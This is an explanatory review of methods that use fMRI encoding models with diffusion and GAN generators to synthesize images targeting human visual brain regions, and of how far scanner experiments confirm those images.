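Early on, nearly all the weight is on the guess. At a_t = 0.36, x′_t is 80 percent guess and 20 percent current latent. By the end, x_t is almost clean and the weight has moved to it.

BrainDiVE uses Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 50 denoising steps and γ = 130. The text prompt is empty, so without the brain gradient the model would generate an arbitrary picture. BrainDiVE shrinks each 512-by-512 image to 224 by 224 before passing it to the CLIP-based encoder. Generating all the images for the paper took about 1,500 hours of computing on Nvidia V100 chips.

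Stable Diffusion was trained on a dataset more than a thousand times the size of ImageNet, and it can generate whole scenes with several people or objects. BrainDiVE also doesn't choose from a list of categories. The set S can contain any voxels, so Luo and colleagues could split a region into clusters of voxels with similar readout weights and generate separate images for each cluster.

BrainDiVE's encoder is easy to swap, and Adeli and colleagues replaced it with their own transformer encoder. For each cluster of related regions, they generated 200 images and displayed the five with the highest predicted response. Luo and colleagues likewise generated 500 or 1,000 images per target and ranked them with the encoder that had guided their generation. Each group therefore optimized its published images twice against the same encoder, first by gradient and then by selection.

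### What guidance does to the embedding

For a picture with the CLIP embedding z, BrainDiVE's normalized readout predicts a voxel's response as

r = w · z/‖z‖ + b

A real embedding has hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show what the gradient does. Suppose w = (2, 1), b = 0, and the current picture's embedding is z = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The prediction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0.

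Since the length of z has no effect on the prediction, the gradient contains only the part of w at right angles to z:

∇r = (w − (w · ẑ) ẑ)/‖z‖, where ẑ = z/‖z‖

In the example this is (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). A step of size 0.5 along it moves the embedding to

(0.6, 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (1.0, 0.5)

The new embedding, (1.0, 0.5), has length 1.118, so the prediction is (2 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.5)/1.118 = 2.236. The embedding points in the same direction as w, so the prediction equals the length of w, √5. No embedding can give a higher prediction, and the gradient at this point is zero.

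I chose a step size that reaches the maximum in one step. With a smaller step of 0.1, the prediction rises only to 2.09. In both cases, guidance only turns the embedding toward w. If θ is the angle between the embedding and w, the prediction is ‖w‖ cos θ + b. For a whole region, w is the average of the voxels' weights.

A text prompt can steer a diffusion model in almost the same way. In one common method, CLIP converts the prompt into an embedding, and the gradient moves the image's embedding toward it. BrainDiVE replaces the prompt's embedding with w, a direction fitted to brain data. For the FFA, w should work much like a prompt asking for faces.

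The analogy to a caption is limited because a caption describes something people might photograph, while the fitting procedure doesn't guarantee that any picture has an embedding pointing along w. The diffusion model may produce an image whose embedding only partly aligns with w, in which case the predicted response will stay below its maximum.

### Which part of the gradient comes from the brain?

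In the worked example the optimizer could move the embedding directly. BrainDiVE has to change a latent, and the GAN methods have to change a code. Let u stand for whatever the optimizer changes, x for the resulting picture and z for its features or embedding. The chain rule then gives a third factor, for the generator, besides those for the readout and the vision network:

∂r/∂u = (∂r/∂z) · (∂z/∂x) · (∂x/∂u)

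| Factor | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| ∂r/∂z | How the predicted response changes with the embedding | Readout weights fitted to brain data |
| ∂z/∂x | How the embedding changes with the pixels | Pretrained vision network, such as CLIP |
| ∂x/∂u | How the pixels change with the code or latent | Pretrained generator |

The first factor depends partly on CLIP as well as on brain data, because the normalized readout subtracts the part of w that lies along the current embedding, and CLIP determines that embedding. For Shinkle and Lescroart, the third factor is the formula that converts Fourier coefficients into pixels, which is not learned. For a network trained from scratch on brain responses, such as Khosla and Wehbe's, the second factor also comes from brain data.

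If two pictures have the same CLIP embedding, BrainDiVE's encoder predicts the same response to both, so the diffusion model, not the brain data, determines which one is produced. A synthesized face may have freckles and soft window light because photographs of faces often do, and neither detail would be evidence about the FFA.

### Editing a photograph

With a normalized linear readout, the embedding direction that maximizes the predicted response is w/‖w‖, which one can compute from the fitted weights without a gradient. García Cerdas, Sartzetaki and colleagues (2025), in *BrainACTIV*, use this direction to edit an existing photograph so that its predicted response in a region goes up or down. They argue that an edited photograph is easier to interpret than a new image. Each BrainDiVE image starts from fresh noise, so it is hard to tell which of its features are due to the target region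 and which are due to chance. With BrainACTIV, one can compare the edited photograph to the original.

The method has four steps:

1. Take w/‖w‖ as the target embedding to raise the response, or −w/‖w‖ to lower it.
2. Move the target closer to the embeddings of real photographs.
3. Rotate the photograph's own embedding part of the way toward the target.
4. Give the rotated embedding to Stable Diffusion, along with a partly noised copy of the photograph.

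Because w may not point toward any real picture, in step 2 García Cerdas and colleagues replace the target with a weighted average of the embeddings of 400,000 photographs. Each photograph's weight is proportional to exp(s/0.01), where s is its cosine similarity to the target. Because s is divided by 0.01, a photograph whose similarity is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 150 times the weight, so the closest matches dominate the average.

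The average reflects biases in those photographs. When the researchers targeted the visual word form area, the edits added tools and food as well as text. They caution that this step favors objects that often appear with a preferred feature, so a preference for small things, for instance, could lead the edits to add food.

Step 3 uses spherical interpolation, which turns one vector toward another at a constant rate. If θ is the angle between the photograph's embedding z and the target z*, scaled to the same length, then turning by a fraction m gives

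z_m = [sin((1 − m)θ)/sin θ] · z + [sin(mθ)/sin θ] · z*

In the worked example, θ is 26.6 degrees. Turning halfway toward w raises the prediction from 2.0 to 2.18, and turning all the way gives the maximum of 2.236. By varying m, an experimenter can make a graded series of pictures from one photograph, which a method that only maximizes the prediction does not provide.

In step 4, an add-on called IP-Adapter lets Stable Diffusion accept an image embedding in place of a text prompt. Denoising starts from the photograph with noise added, a technique called SDEdit, so the result keeps much of the original layout. Adding more noise allows larger changes. At the strongest setting in the main experiments, denoising starts 60 percent of the way to pure noise.

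García Cerdas and colleagues found that the strongest edits had an average L2 distance of 29 to 32 from the originals, depending on the region, compared with 79 between randomly paired photographs. The edits preserve the layout, but the changes are large and visible, and the method has no perturbation budget to keep them small.

The same arithmetic can separate two regions that prefer the same category. Subtracting the OFA's target embedding from the FFA's gives a direction along which the FFA's predicted response should rise relative to the OFA's. Moving a photograph both ways along this direction exaggerates the features that distinguish the two regions in the model.

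### Building the response into the embedding space

BrainACTIV assumes that a single direction in CLIP's space captures what a region prefers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, question this for less-studied regions, where the pictures that evoke the strongest responses can be scattered across the space. Their system, Vis-Lens, trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses CLIP embeddings into a smaller code and reconstructs them. During training, it pulls pictures that evoked above-average responses toward one center in the code space and the rest toward another. The pull is tighter the further a response is from average, in either direction.

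To edit a photograph, the system moves the photograph's code toward one of the centers, converts the result back into a CLIP embedding, and passes that to a diffusion model. It does not run an optimization loop for each image. The measured responses shape the space directly, so this step does not need an encoding model, although Zhao and colleagues use one to evaluate the results.

In their comparison, Vis-Lens lowered the predicted response further than BrainACTIV in all seven regions tested. BrainACTIV raised it further in the FFA, OFA and EBA, Vis-Lens raised it further in three regions with less familiar preferences, and the two tied in a scene area. This fits the argument that a single direction is good enough for faces and bodies but not for every region, though three regions are limited evidence.

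### Searching the embedding space

*NeuroVolve* also works on an embedding, but its encoder is nonlinear, so no formula gives the best direction. The embedding comes from BLIP-Diffusion, an image generator that summarizes a picture as 16 lists of 768 numbers. The encoder, a small network trained on one person's brain data, predicts voxel responses from these 12,288 numbers. The search starts from the embedding of a real image and follows the encoder's gradient, typically for 300 steps. BLIP-Diffusion generates a picture only after the search, using the final embedding, an empty text prompt and 50 denoising steps.

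The gradient stops at the embedding, so the search uses neither of the pretrained factors in the chain rule. Brain data alone shaped the encoder's gradient, although BLIP still determines what each embedding looks like as a picture. Stopping at the embedding also saves computation, because BrainDiVE and the GAN methods have to backpropagate through an image generator at every step.

The drawback is that the encoder predicts the response from the embedding rather than from the finished picture. An optimized embedding may be unlike that of any real image, and BLIP-Diffusion may then generate a picture whose predicted response is lower than the embedding's. The researchers therefore check the finished pictures with a separate, CLIP-based encoder. They also shuffled the 16 lists during training, because their order has no meaning and the search could exploit an encoder that relied on it.

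For a set of pictures aimed at the amygdala, a deep brain structure with a large role in emotion, the researchers stopped each search early, using the first checkpoint at which the CLIP-based prediction had made 95 percent of its largest change. These pictures kept more of their starting photographs, while later ones often converged on very similar content.

*NeuroVolve* also has more careful objectives for pairs of regions. To drive regions A and B together, it maximizes

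½(r_A + r_B) − ½|r_A − r_B|

which is equal to whichever of the two predicted responses is smaller. The optimizer can make progress only by raising the weaker one. *NeuroGen*'s sum lacks this property. It gives responses of 1.6 and 0 the same score as 0.8 and 0.8, while *NeuroVolve* scores them at 0 and 0.8.

To raise A while lowering B, it maximizes

½(r_A − r_B) − ½|r_A + r_B|

which is the smaller of r_A and −r_B. Again the optimizer cannot succeed by working on one region and ignoring the other. Starting from a photograph of a cat, raising the FFA and lowering the PPA gave human faces against a plain background, and raising both gave faces with buildings or other surroundings.

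### Search without gradients

An image search can use an encoding model without computing its gradient. Jang and Kragel (2025), in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, did this for the amygdala and several of its parts. They fitted encoders to fMRI recordings of 20 people watching the film *500 Days of Summer*, using features from EmoNet, a network that sorts scenes into 20 emotional categories. An evolutionary algorithm then searched the input codes of an image generator trained on ImageNet. Such an algorithm generates images from random codes, scores them with the encoder, randomly varies the highest-scoring codes to make new ones, and repeats.

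The approach usually needs many more evaluations than a gradient search, but it works with any system that returns a score, including a living brain. *XDream* (2020) describes such a tool for experiments on visual neurons. In one test, its genetic algorithm received only each picture's distance from a hidden target image, and it found the target within 10,000 presentations. An encoding model can easily score that many images.

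Searching with the encoder avoids the scanning time, but the result is only as good as the encoder. In Jang and Kragel's study, the average correlation between predicted and recorded amygdala activity was about 0.05, which was reliably above chance but very low. The algorithm still produced about 80 pictures for the amygdala and for each of its parts. An optimizer can raise a weak encoder's output as easily as a strong one's, so we cannot tell from a high predicted response how much of the picture reflects the brain.

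## What do the images show, and how much of that is the model grading itself?

The images mostly show what neuroscientists would expect. As *NeuroVolve* raises the predicted response, images for the FFA turn into faces, those for the PPA into buildings and landscapes, those for the EBA into body parts, and those for a word-selective region into letter-like patterns. Images for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, fill with fine texture and hard edges. Images for hV4, an intermediate area, have vivid colors, curves and repeating motifs.

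Hwang, Adeli and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Mapping of Visual Categorical Selectivity Across the Whole Brain*, saw a similar progression when they ran BrainDiVE with a transformer encoder. Their V1 images were cluttered scenes, their V4 images had smoother, recognizable objects, and nearly all their FFA images were close-up faces, often with an obvious emotional expression. They also measured fine detail as the share of an image's spectral power above 10 percent of the maximum spatial frequency. For one participant, this share fell from 0.65 percent in the V1 images to 0.42 percent for V2, 0.25 percent for V4 and 0.13 percent for the FFA. This order matches classic recordings from animals. The measurement is computed directly from the pixels, so unlike most other checks, it doesn't rely on a network to assess the images.

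### BrainDiVE's category test

Luo and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each of five groups of voxels, which respond most to faces, places, bodies, words and food, respectively. They kept the 200 images with the highest predicted response. For comparison, they took the 200 NSD photographs that evoked the highest measured response in the same voxels. A network then sorted every image into one of the five categories by finding the closest match among short captions such as "A photo of a face".

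The table gives the percentage of images that landed in the expected category, for subject 1 and averaged over all eight people.

| Target | Generated, subject 1 | Photographs, subject 1 | Generated, average | Photographs, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 69.5 | 42.5 | 70.1 | 38.5 |
| Places | 97.5 | 66.5 | 97.5 | 70.9 |
| Bodies | 75.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 | 57.3 |
| Words | 60.0 | 31.5 | 55.0 | 28.3 |
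| Food | 89.0 | 68.0 | 82.6 | 59.7 |

The generated images scored higher in all 40 comparisons (eight people, five categories), though for bodies the margin was sometimes tiny.

However, one CLIP model (ViT-B/16) guided the images and a larger one (CoCa ViT-L/14) graded them. Both learned to match pictures with captions from the same two billion web images, so they probably share many errors. Their tasks are also nearly the same, because guidance toward face voxels works much like a prompt for faces, and the grader measures how close an image is to captions about faces.

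This is a fairly minor problem for the category labels, since anyone can look at the pictures and see the faces. The comparison with photographs is more doubtful. NSD photographs are busy scenes, and the grader had to give each one a single label, so a picture of someone eating lunch might count as food. Even a portrait could be labeled as a body, because "A photo of a person" was one of the captions for bodies.

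Luo and colleagues also picked the photographs by measured response, which is noisy, and the generated images by predicted response, which isn't. *NeuroVolve* separates the effect of selection from that of generation, again with CoCa as the grader but with only four categories. Of the 100 photographs with the highest measured FFA response, CoCa classified 45.5 percent as faces on average. The figure rose to 60.0 percent when an encoder picked the photographs, and to 84.8 percent for generated images. For the PPA the three figures were 73.0, 90.9 and 97.9 percent, so nearly three quarters of the generated images' apparent advantage came from how the researchers chose the photographs. For the EBA they were almost equal, at 68.3, 69.9 and 70.9 percent.

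It is unclear why an encoder's picks fit the categories better. Its predictions may filter out scanner noise and so rank the images more accurately, or they may favor clean examples of a category more than the brain's responses do. Category scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What human raters saw

Luo and colleagues also asked people to judge the images, which avoids the problem of using CLIP to grade them. Ten raters recruited online answered each question. They compared a group of images made for the FFA with a group made for the OFA and said which had more photorealistic faces, more animals, or more abstract shapes and lines, or answered "same". They then made the same comparisons for the photographs with the highest measured responses.

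For the four people who finished NSD, raters said the generated FFA images had more photorealistic faces in 79, 89, 60 and 52 percent of comparisons, and the generated OFA images in 11, 4, 15 and 22 percent. The difference was smaller in the photographs, at 45, 43, 34 and 41 percent for the FFA and 25, 22, 21 and 18 percent for the OFA. Raters usually found more animals and abstract shapes in the OFA images. But for two of the four people, the gap in animal content was smaller in the generated images than in the photographs.

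Raters also compared images for subdivisions that Luo and colleagues found by clustering the readout weights. In the occipital place area, another region that responds to scenes, the images generated for one cluster showed mainly indoor scenes and those for the other mainly outdoor ones. In the food-selective voxels, the images for one cluster showed more colorful food, with more fruit and vegetables. The generated images were almost certain to differ because the clusters came from the encoder's own weights. The photographs differed in the same direction, and they are better evidence because Luo and colleagues ranked them by measured response.

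The raters' answers are good evidence of what the pictures contain, but not of whether the pictures affected the raters, who only described them. The study did not test whether the images changed what anyone perceived, felt or chose.

### A second encoder as a check

As a safeguard, *NeuroVolve* scores the finished images with a second, CLIP-based encoder that plays no part in the optimization. In the examples for the FFA and hV4, this encoder's prediction also rose overall during the search.

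Using a second encoder is an improvement, because it would probably expose a high score that came only from a quirk in the first. But the researchers fitted both encoders to the same people's data. For each person, the second encoder's training photographs even included the 500 that the team had set aside to decide when to stop training the first. If a region happened to respond strongly to a few photographs during those scans, both encoders could learn that chance response.

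They could also pick up the same bias from the choice of photographs. Hwang and colleagues found a patch of one person's cortex that seemed to respond most strongly to zebras, and they warn that this may only reflect the large number of zebras and giraffes in NSD. A second encoder fitted to NSD would probably show the same preference.

The second encoder also chooses the best 50 or 100 pictures out of 1,000. Its predictions for those pictures are high partly because of this selection, and *NeuroVolve* acknowledges that they are not an independent statistical test. Fitting the two encoders to responses from different photographs and different scanning sessions would make the check stricter, but the encoders would be somewhat less accurate.

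### Checking against recorded responses

Hwang and colleagues used existing scans for a tougher check. They divided each person's cortex into 1,000 patches and studied 175 to 196 of them. These patches lay mostly outside the known visual areas, responded reliably to pictures, and were relatively easy to predict. For each patch, they collected the 32 images with the highest predicted response, either from ImageNet or from 400 images generated with BrainDiVE. Some sets had a striking theme, such as skateboarding, a child eating, or hands using tools.

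They averaged the CLIP embeddings of the 32 images to get a label for the patch. Then they ranked NSD photographs that the encoder had not seen in training by their similarity to the label, and compared this ranking with the measured responses. If the label is right, the most similar photographs should have evoked the strongest responses.

Labels from BrainDiVE images did better than chance in 600 of 744 patches across four people. Baseline labels, made from the 32 training photographs with the highest measured responses, did better than chance in 604. The average rank correlation was about 0.16 for both. When the labels for one person came from the other three people's data, BrainDiVE labels had a slightly higher average correlation than the baseline, 0.094 against 0.086, but did better than chance in fewer patches.

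Hwang and colleagues conclude that their encoder generally beats the baseline, but for the synthesized images these numbers look more like a tie. The encoder is still useful because it can suggest concepts that nobody saw in the scanner. The test also concerns only the labels. The researchers did not scan anyone viewing the synthesized images, and they say it remains unknown whether those images would evoke stronger responses than photographs.

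### What the generator contributes

Targeting the same region with different generators can help separate the generator's contribution from the brain's. The BigGAN methods of Ratan Murty and colleagues and of Gu and colleagues (NeuroGen) are tied to ImageNet's categories, none of which is the human face. When Luo and colleagues compared top images for the FFA, NeuroGen's contained more animal faces, while BrainDiVE's images and the photographs with the highest measured responses contained mostly human faces. The two systems also use different encoders, which may explain some of the difference, but ImageNet is the most likely source of the extra animal faces. Someone who saw only NeuroGen's images might wrongly conclude that the FFA responds especially strongly to dogs.

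Diffusion models can generate whole scenes, but their own biases affect the images. Luo and colleagues looked at the intermediate steps of BrainDiVE and found that the brain gradient and the diffusion model sometimes worked against each other. In one image for body voxels, the gradient was adding an extra arm after the diffusion model had already formed three normal bodies. In an image for word voxels, the gradient pushed toward horizontal words and the diffusion model warped them. Garbled lettering is therefore not evidence that word areas prefer garbled letters. BrainDiVE's score for words, the lowest in the table, may partly reflect the diffusion model's poor rendering of text.

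Shinkle and Lescroart used no generative model and still got images that fit the known preferences of visual areas, so a generator can't be the source of all such features. But their method relies on a pretrained vision network. BrainDiVE's table compares the generated images only with photographs. A simple control would be to run the diffusion model with guidance switched off, or with readout weights fitted to shuffled responses, and put those images through the category test too.

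### Which feature drives the response?

Even a perfect generator would produce images that are hard to interpret. A picture of a face also contains skin, hair, a rounded outline and perhaps a collar, and a high response doesn't show which of these matters. The object's category can also be a misleading guide to what drives the response. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes how a single visual neuron might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. One hypothesis is that such neurons respond to a "critical feature", a smaller pattern that recurs across unrelated objects and is hard for people to notice.

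The natural way to find a critical feature is to change it and leave everything else alone. *From Activation to Specificity* automates this with a system called BrainTRACE. For a concept such as surfing, a language model and an image generator produce three kinds of picture: ones that show the concept, related ones that don't (a beach, a wave), and edited copies of the first kind with the concept removed. An encoder predicts the response to each. The score for the edits is

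specificity = response to the original − highest response to any edited copy

so a region that responds to the water or the surfer's pose will score poorly.

The tests covered 260 concepts. For one participant, about 70 percent of the regions that an activation-based method had linked to a concept failed the specificity test, including one linked to surfing. Choosing regions by specificity instead reduced the failure rate to 23 percent. The test is strict, since one edited copy that keeps the predicted response high can outweigh several that lower it, and some failures may come from bad edits. Faces, bodies and words each had at least 90 percent of their 100 most specific voxels inside the expected areas, compared with 74 percent for places.

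These results are mostly about the encoder. Of 260 cases, 173 passed the comparison with related pictures on predicted responses to generated images, but only 47 passed on recorded responses to NSD photographs. The authors attribute much of the drop to NSD having few suitable photographs for many concepts. They had no recorded responses to the edited copies, so the 101 cases that passed the editing test did so on predictions alone.

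Grosbard, Geva and Yovel (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Encoding Reveals Fine-Grained Functional Selectivity in Human Visual Cortex*, looked for critical features one voxel at a time. Their encoder divides a photograph into small pieces of information called image tokens. They picked the 50 tokens that contributed most to a voxel's predicted response, translated them into words, and had a language model condense the words into a short description. An image editor then removed the described feature from photographs with high responses or added it to photographs with low ones.

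The predicted response fell when critical features were removed and rose when they were added. Adding a critical feature raised it more than adding a randomly chosen feature from the same high-response photographs. Within the FFA, the descriptions differed from voxel to voxel: one mentioned uniforms, another mentioned facial features, glasses and hats, and a third mentioned close-up animal faces.

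The encoder that supplied the features also scored the edits, so the experiment shows only that the descriptions capture what the encoder uses. Grosbard and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their analysis "causal at the model level but correlational with respect to the brain". To find out whether uniforms affect that voxel's response, someone would have to show the original and edited photographs to a person in a scanner.

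## Do the images drive the targeted regions in real brains?

Four research groups have scanned people looking at images selected or synthesized with an encoding model, and the targeted region usually responded more strongly to these than to comparison images. The experiments are small, with 34 participants in total, and in each one the team that developed the method also tested it.

How much such a result means depends on the comparison images. Synthesized images can fairly easily beat images with an average predicted response. The best photographs out of tens of thousands are much harder to beat, and so far synthesized images have mostly tied with them.

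### Maximal images against average ones

Gu and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had recorded how human brain regions respond to images synthesized to produce a chosen level of activity. They targeted FFA1 (one of the two patches into which researchers often divide the FFA), the EBA, and VWFA1, a patch of the visual word form area. For each target they prepared four sets of 40 images:

- photographs with the highest predicted responses
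- photographs with predicted responses closest to average
- NeuroGen images with the highest predicted responses
- NeuroGen images with predicted responses closest to average

A group encoder made the predictions by averaging the outputs of eight models, one for each NSD participant. The photographs came from the 72,000 in NSD that were each shown to only one participant.

Six people then viewed all 480 images in a 3-tesla scanner. None of them had contributed data to the encoder, so the experiment tested whether the images' effects generalized to new people. Each image appeared for 2 seconds, followed by a 1-second gap. Each 27-second block showed images from only one set and included one immediate repeat, which participants had to report with a button press to keep them alert. A session had 70 to 100 blocks, enough to show most images only once or twice.

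To compare two sets of images, the researchers fitted a linear mixed-effects model:

y = Xβ + Zα + ε

Here y is the measured responses, X records which set each image belonged to, and β is the difference between the sets. Zα accounts for each person's deviation from that difference, and ε is noise. They then shuffled the set labels 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled data gave a larger difference than the real data.

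In all three target regions, both the maximal photographs and the maximal synthesized images evoked significantly higher responses than their average counterparts. This was usually true in related regions too, such as the other face areas for the FFA1 images. In three smaller body and word areas, neither kind of maximal image beat its average counterpart.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their statistical model, which allows for differences between people but not between images. A few unusually effective pictures among the 40 could produce a significant result that a fresh set of 40 might not repeat. Grouping similar images into blocks makes the slow blood response easier to measure, but people may pay more attention during a run of faces than during a run of miscellaneous pictures. Attention raises activity in visual areas, so it could account for some of the difference.

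### Does a better encoder give more control?

The maximal images worked better in some people than in others. Gu and colleagues measured the size of the effect in each person and region with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual responses:

d = (average response to maximal images − average response to average images) / standard deviation

They found that d was generally larger where the group encoder was more accurate. This association was highly significant overall for both photographs and synthesized images. They conclude that more accurate encoders lead to more precise control.

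That is plausible, but the evidence is partly circular. The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and measured responses to images from the same session. Predicted responses are high for the maximal images and near zero for the average images, so if someone's FFA1 responds more to the maximal images, that person's correlation automatically goes up. The images made for the other two regions weaken this effect but don't remove it. A noisy scan would also lower both the correlation and the difference in response. Testing accuracy on a separate set of photographs would have removed the circularity, but not the effect of noise.

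### Driving one region more than another

A picture that excites the FFA will probably excite other face areas too, and Gu and colleagues did not try to prevent this. A more specific test is to compare a region's response to images made for it with its response to images made for other regions.

Shinkle and Lescroart did this for five regions: V3 (an early visual area), LO (which responds to objects), the FFA, the EBA, and the retrosplenial complex (RSC), which responds to scenes. The same procedure produced all the images, so their odd, artificial look can't explain a difference between the images.

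In the first test, two people viewed images synthesized with their own encoding models. In each person, four of the five regions responded more to the images made for them than to the others. Only four of the ten differences were significant: the EBA, FFA and RSC in one person and the FFA in the other. The tests had little statistical power because each was an independent two-sample t-test on just 20 values (18 degrees of freedom). With ten tests at the 5 percent level, there is about a 40 percent chance of at least one false positive, but four would be very unlikely.

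For the second test, Shinkle and Lescroart synthesized new images from the average predictions for one group of four people and showed them to a different group of four. V3, the EBA and the FFA responded significantly more to the images made for them than to the other images. The RSC also responded more to its own images, but the difference was not significant. LO showed no such advantage, perhaps because nearly all the images contained something like an object.

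The study scanned only four people across the two tests. It shows that the FFA images drive the FFA more strongly than the RSC images do, but because it included no photographs, we can't tell whether they drive it more strongly than an ordinary portrait would.

### Pulling V1 and V4 apart

It is harder to raise one area's response while lowering that of another area with similar preferences. Gifford, Jastrzębowska and colleagues (2024) attempted this with V1 and V4 in *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex*. The study, later published in Nature Human Behaviour, showed participants photographs in the scanner, so it tests an encoder's predictions but not image synthesis.

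For each of NSD's 73,000 photographs, Gifford and colleagues predicted the average response of both areas. They then ranked the photographs in two ways:

sum = r_V1 + r_V4

difference = r_V1 − r_V4

The top and bottom 25 photographs in each ranking formed four sets. The photographs with the highest sums, which should drive both areas, included cluttered, warm-colored food. Those with the lowest sums were pictures like empty skies. Photographs predicted to raise V1 responses and lower V4 responses had fine texture throughout, such as green vegetation. Those predicted to do the opposite showed objects on plain backgrounds, such as a plane in the sky.

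The baseline for each brain area was a batch of 25 photographs. The researchers drew a million random batches and kept the one whose average predicted response was most typical for that area.

Six new people viewed each photograph six times. The researchers shuffled the order, which avoids the problem with blocks, and matched the average brightness of every photograph to the gray background. Participants had to press a button whenever the cartoon character Buzz Lightyear appeared. These controls are better than those in most of the other experiments.

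With four sets and two areas, there were eight predictions to check. Gifford and colleagues counted a prediction as confirmed if the difference from baseline was significant in at least four of the six people. If each person has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the probability that four or more of the six pass by luck is

15 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95² + 6 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95 + 0.05⁶ ≈ 0.00009

or about 1 in 12,000. Seven of the eight predictions passed. The failure was in V4, which did not respond reliably more than baseline to the photographs meant to raise V4 and lower V1.

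There are at least two possible reasons for this. The encoders explained 53 percent of the predictable variance in V4, compared with 78 percent in V1, so the V4 predictions were less reliable. The predicted responses of the two areas also rose and fell together across most photographs, so few pictures were predicted to activate one area much more than the other.

A second session tested patterns of activity instead of averages. For every pair of photographs in a set of 50, Gifford and colleagues calculated how similar the two response patterns were in V1 and in V4, then correlated the two lists of similarities. A high correlation means that the two areas group the photographs in much the same way. The team searched for one set of 50 with a high predicted correlation and another with a predicted correlation near zero, and the measured correlations in the six new people differed from baseline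 as predicted.

Many photographs in the first of these sets had sky in the upper half. In both V1 and V4, a plain sky lowers the response of voxels that cover the upper part of the visual field. Pictures with sky therefore evoke similar responses within each area, and these differ from the responses to pictures without sky. This shows that one can use an encoder to control more than a region's average response, although the control here came from a very simple feature of the photographs.

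### Separating two face areas

Unlike V1 and V4, which differ in well-known ways, the FFA and OFA both respond most to faces, so a method that could only produce "a face" would drive both areas. Henderson, Luo and colleagues reported in *Generative modeling tools for characterizing human higher visual cortex* (2025) that BrainDiVE images could activate the FFA and OFA differentially in human participants. The team, which includes several of BrainDiVE's developers, gave a fuller account in *Diffusion-based stimulus optimization reveals functional organization across higher visual cortex* (2026), based on scans of 12 new participants.

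This is probably the best evidence so far for fine control with synthesized images. The scans indicate that the differences human raters saw between BrainDiVE's FFA and OFA images correspond at least partly to a real difference between the two areas, and are not only artifacts of the encoder.

The same study found a back-to-front gradient in the occipital place area. The researchers suggest that it reflects scene properties, including distance and whether the scene is indoors. Such a gradient is hard to look for with a standard localizer, which only separates scenes from other things.

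The images made for different regions also exaggerated particular low-level and mid-level image statistics. The researchers take this as a sign that category-selective regions are tuned to continuous features as well as categories. Because of this exaggeration, images for two regions may differ in many simple ways at once, so the scans don't show which difference separates the OFA from the FFA.

### Synthesized images against the best photographs

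Synthesized images should in principle be able to drive a brain region more strongly than any photograph, because an optimizer isn't limited to pictures that someone has taken. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), gradient ascent on Meta's brain model produced an image with a predicted FFA response about four times that of a portrait photograph. However, the comparison used only one photograph and one line drawing, and nobody viewed the optimized image in a scanner. The developers caution that the model isn't treating the image as a face in any everyday sense. The optimizer has found an input that suits the underlying video network's face-like features better than photographs do.

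The synthesized images had nothing close to a fourfold advantage over photographs in measured brain responses. Gu and colleagues found no significant difference between the maximal synthesized images and the maximal photographs in FFA1 or the EBA, and the photographs produced stronger responses in VWFA1.

The result in the word area is probably because BigGAN, the generator behind NeuroGen, can't generate readable text. The synthesized images showed objects that usually carry text, such as speedometers, bottles and watches, but the lettering was unreadable. The best photographs showed things like road signs. The encoder still predicted high responses to the synthesized images, so this is a small example of optimization that worked on the model but fell short in the brain.

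Gu and colleagues compared the two kinds of maximal image in 14 regions, including areas related to the three targets. Photographs produced stronger responses in three regions and synthesized images in two, with no significant difference in the other nine.

The more interesting of the two wins is in a face area of the anterior temporal lobe, the highest-level face area the researchers examined. Synthesized images also won there in a second session, when they were personalized to each participant. The researchers suggest that slightly unnatural faces are novel and draw more attention. If so, the advantage comes from the generator's flaws as much as from the optimization.

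The photographs were also a weak comparison in this area. The maximal photographs did not drive it significantly more than the average photographs did, and the same is true of the body area where synthesized images won. Gu and colleagues had chosen the photographs for FFA1 and the EBA, not for these two areas. The two wins show that synthesized images can sometimes drive an area that the chosen photographs don't, but not that optimization beats the best photographs for that area.

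### A win on selectivity

The 12-person BrainDiVE study reports a clearer advantage for synthesized images, which produced significantly greater category selectivity than natural images. The team also reported this result at the Vision Sciences Society meeting in May 2026.

Selectivity depends on the gap between a region's response to its preferred category and its responses to others, so it can increase without a stronger response to the preferred category. Suppose photographs of faces evoke a response of 1.0 in the FFA and other photographs evoke 0.4. If synthesized faces also evoke 1.0, but synthesized places and food evoke only 0.2, the gap widens from 0.6 to 0.8 even though the response to faces is unchanged.

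This could easily happen with BrainDiVE, since a photograph of a street may include several faces, while an image optimized for a place area is more likely to show only buildings. Cleaner pictures are useful for mapping the brain, largely regardless of whether the gain comes from the top or the bottom of the range. But the source of the gain matters a great deal in judging whether synthesis can push a region beyond its normal range.

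The result also depends on which natural images serve as the baseline. Synthesized images could be more selective than a typical set of face and scene photographs, yet only match the photographs with the highest predicted responses.

The successful scanner tests seem to conflict with Ruolin Wang and colleagues' finding that encoding models did not predict responses to synthetic images. One possible explanation is that the tests only require the encoder to be right about the average response to a set of images. An encoder could correctly predict that images made for the FFA will drive the FFA on average, but still be poor at ranking the images within the set. The type of synthetic image probably matters too. Gu and colleagues found that their encoder was about as accurate for NeuroGen images as for photographs, with only a nonsignificant trend in favor of photographs.

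### Raising and lowering the amygdala

The amygdala is a difficult target because it has a weak fMRI signal and isn't primarily a visual structure. *NeuroVolve* describes a test with five sets of 65 images. Three sets were photographs from the pool of 72,000 that Gu and colleagues used, chosen for the highest predicted amygdala response, the lowest, or the closest to zero. For the other two sets, the researchers started from the 65 near-zero photographs and optimized them to raise the predicted response in one set and lower it in the other.

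The images designed to raise the response mostly showed human faces with strong expressions, often with open mouths and visible teeth. Those designed to lower it showed buildings, vehicles and other outdoor structures, without people. Both sets resembled the corresponding photographs.

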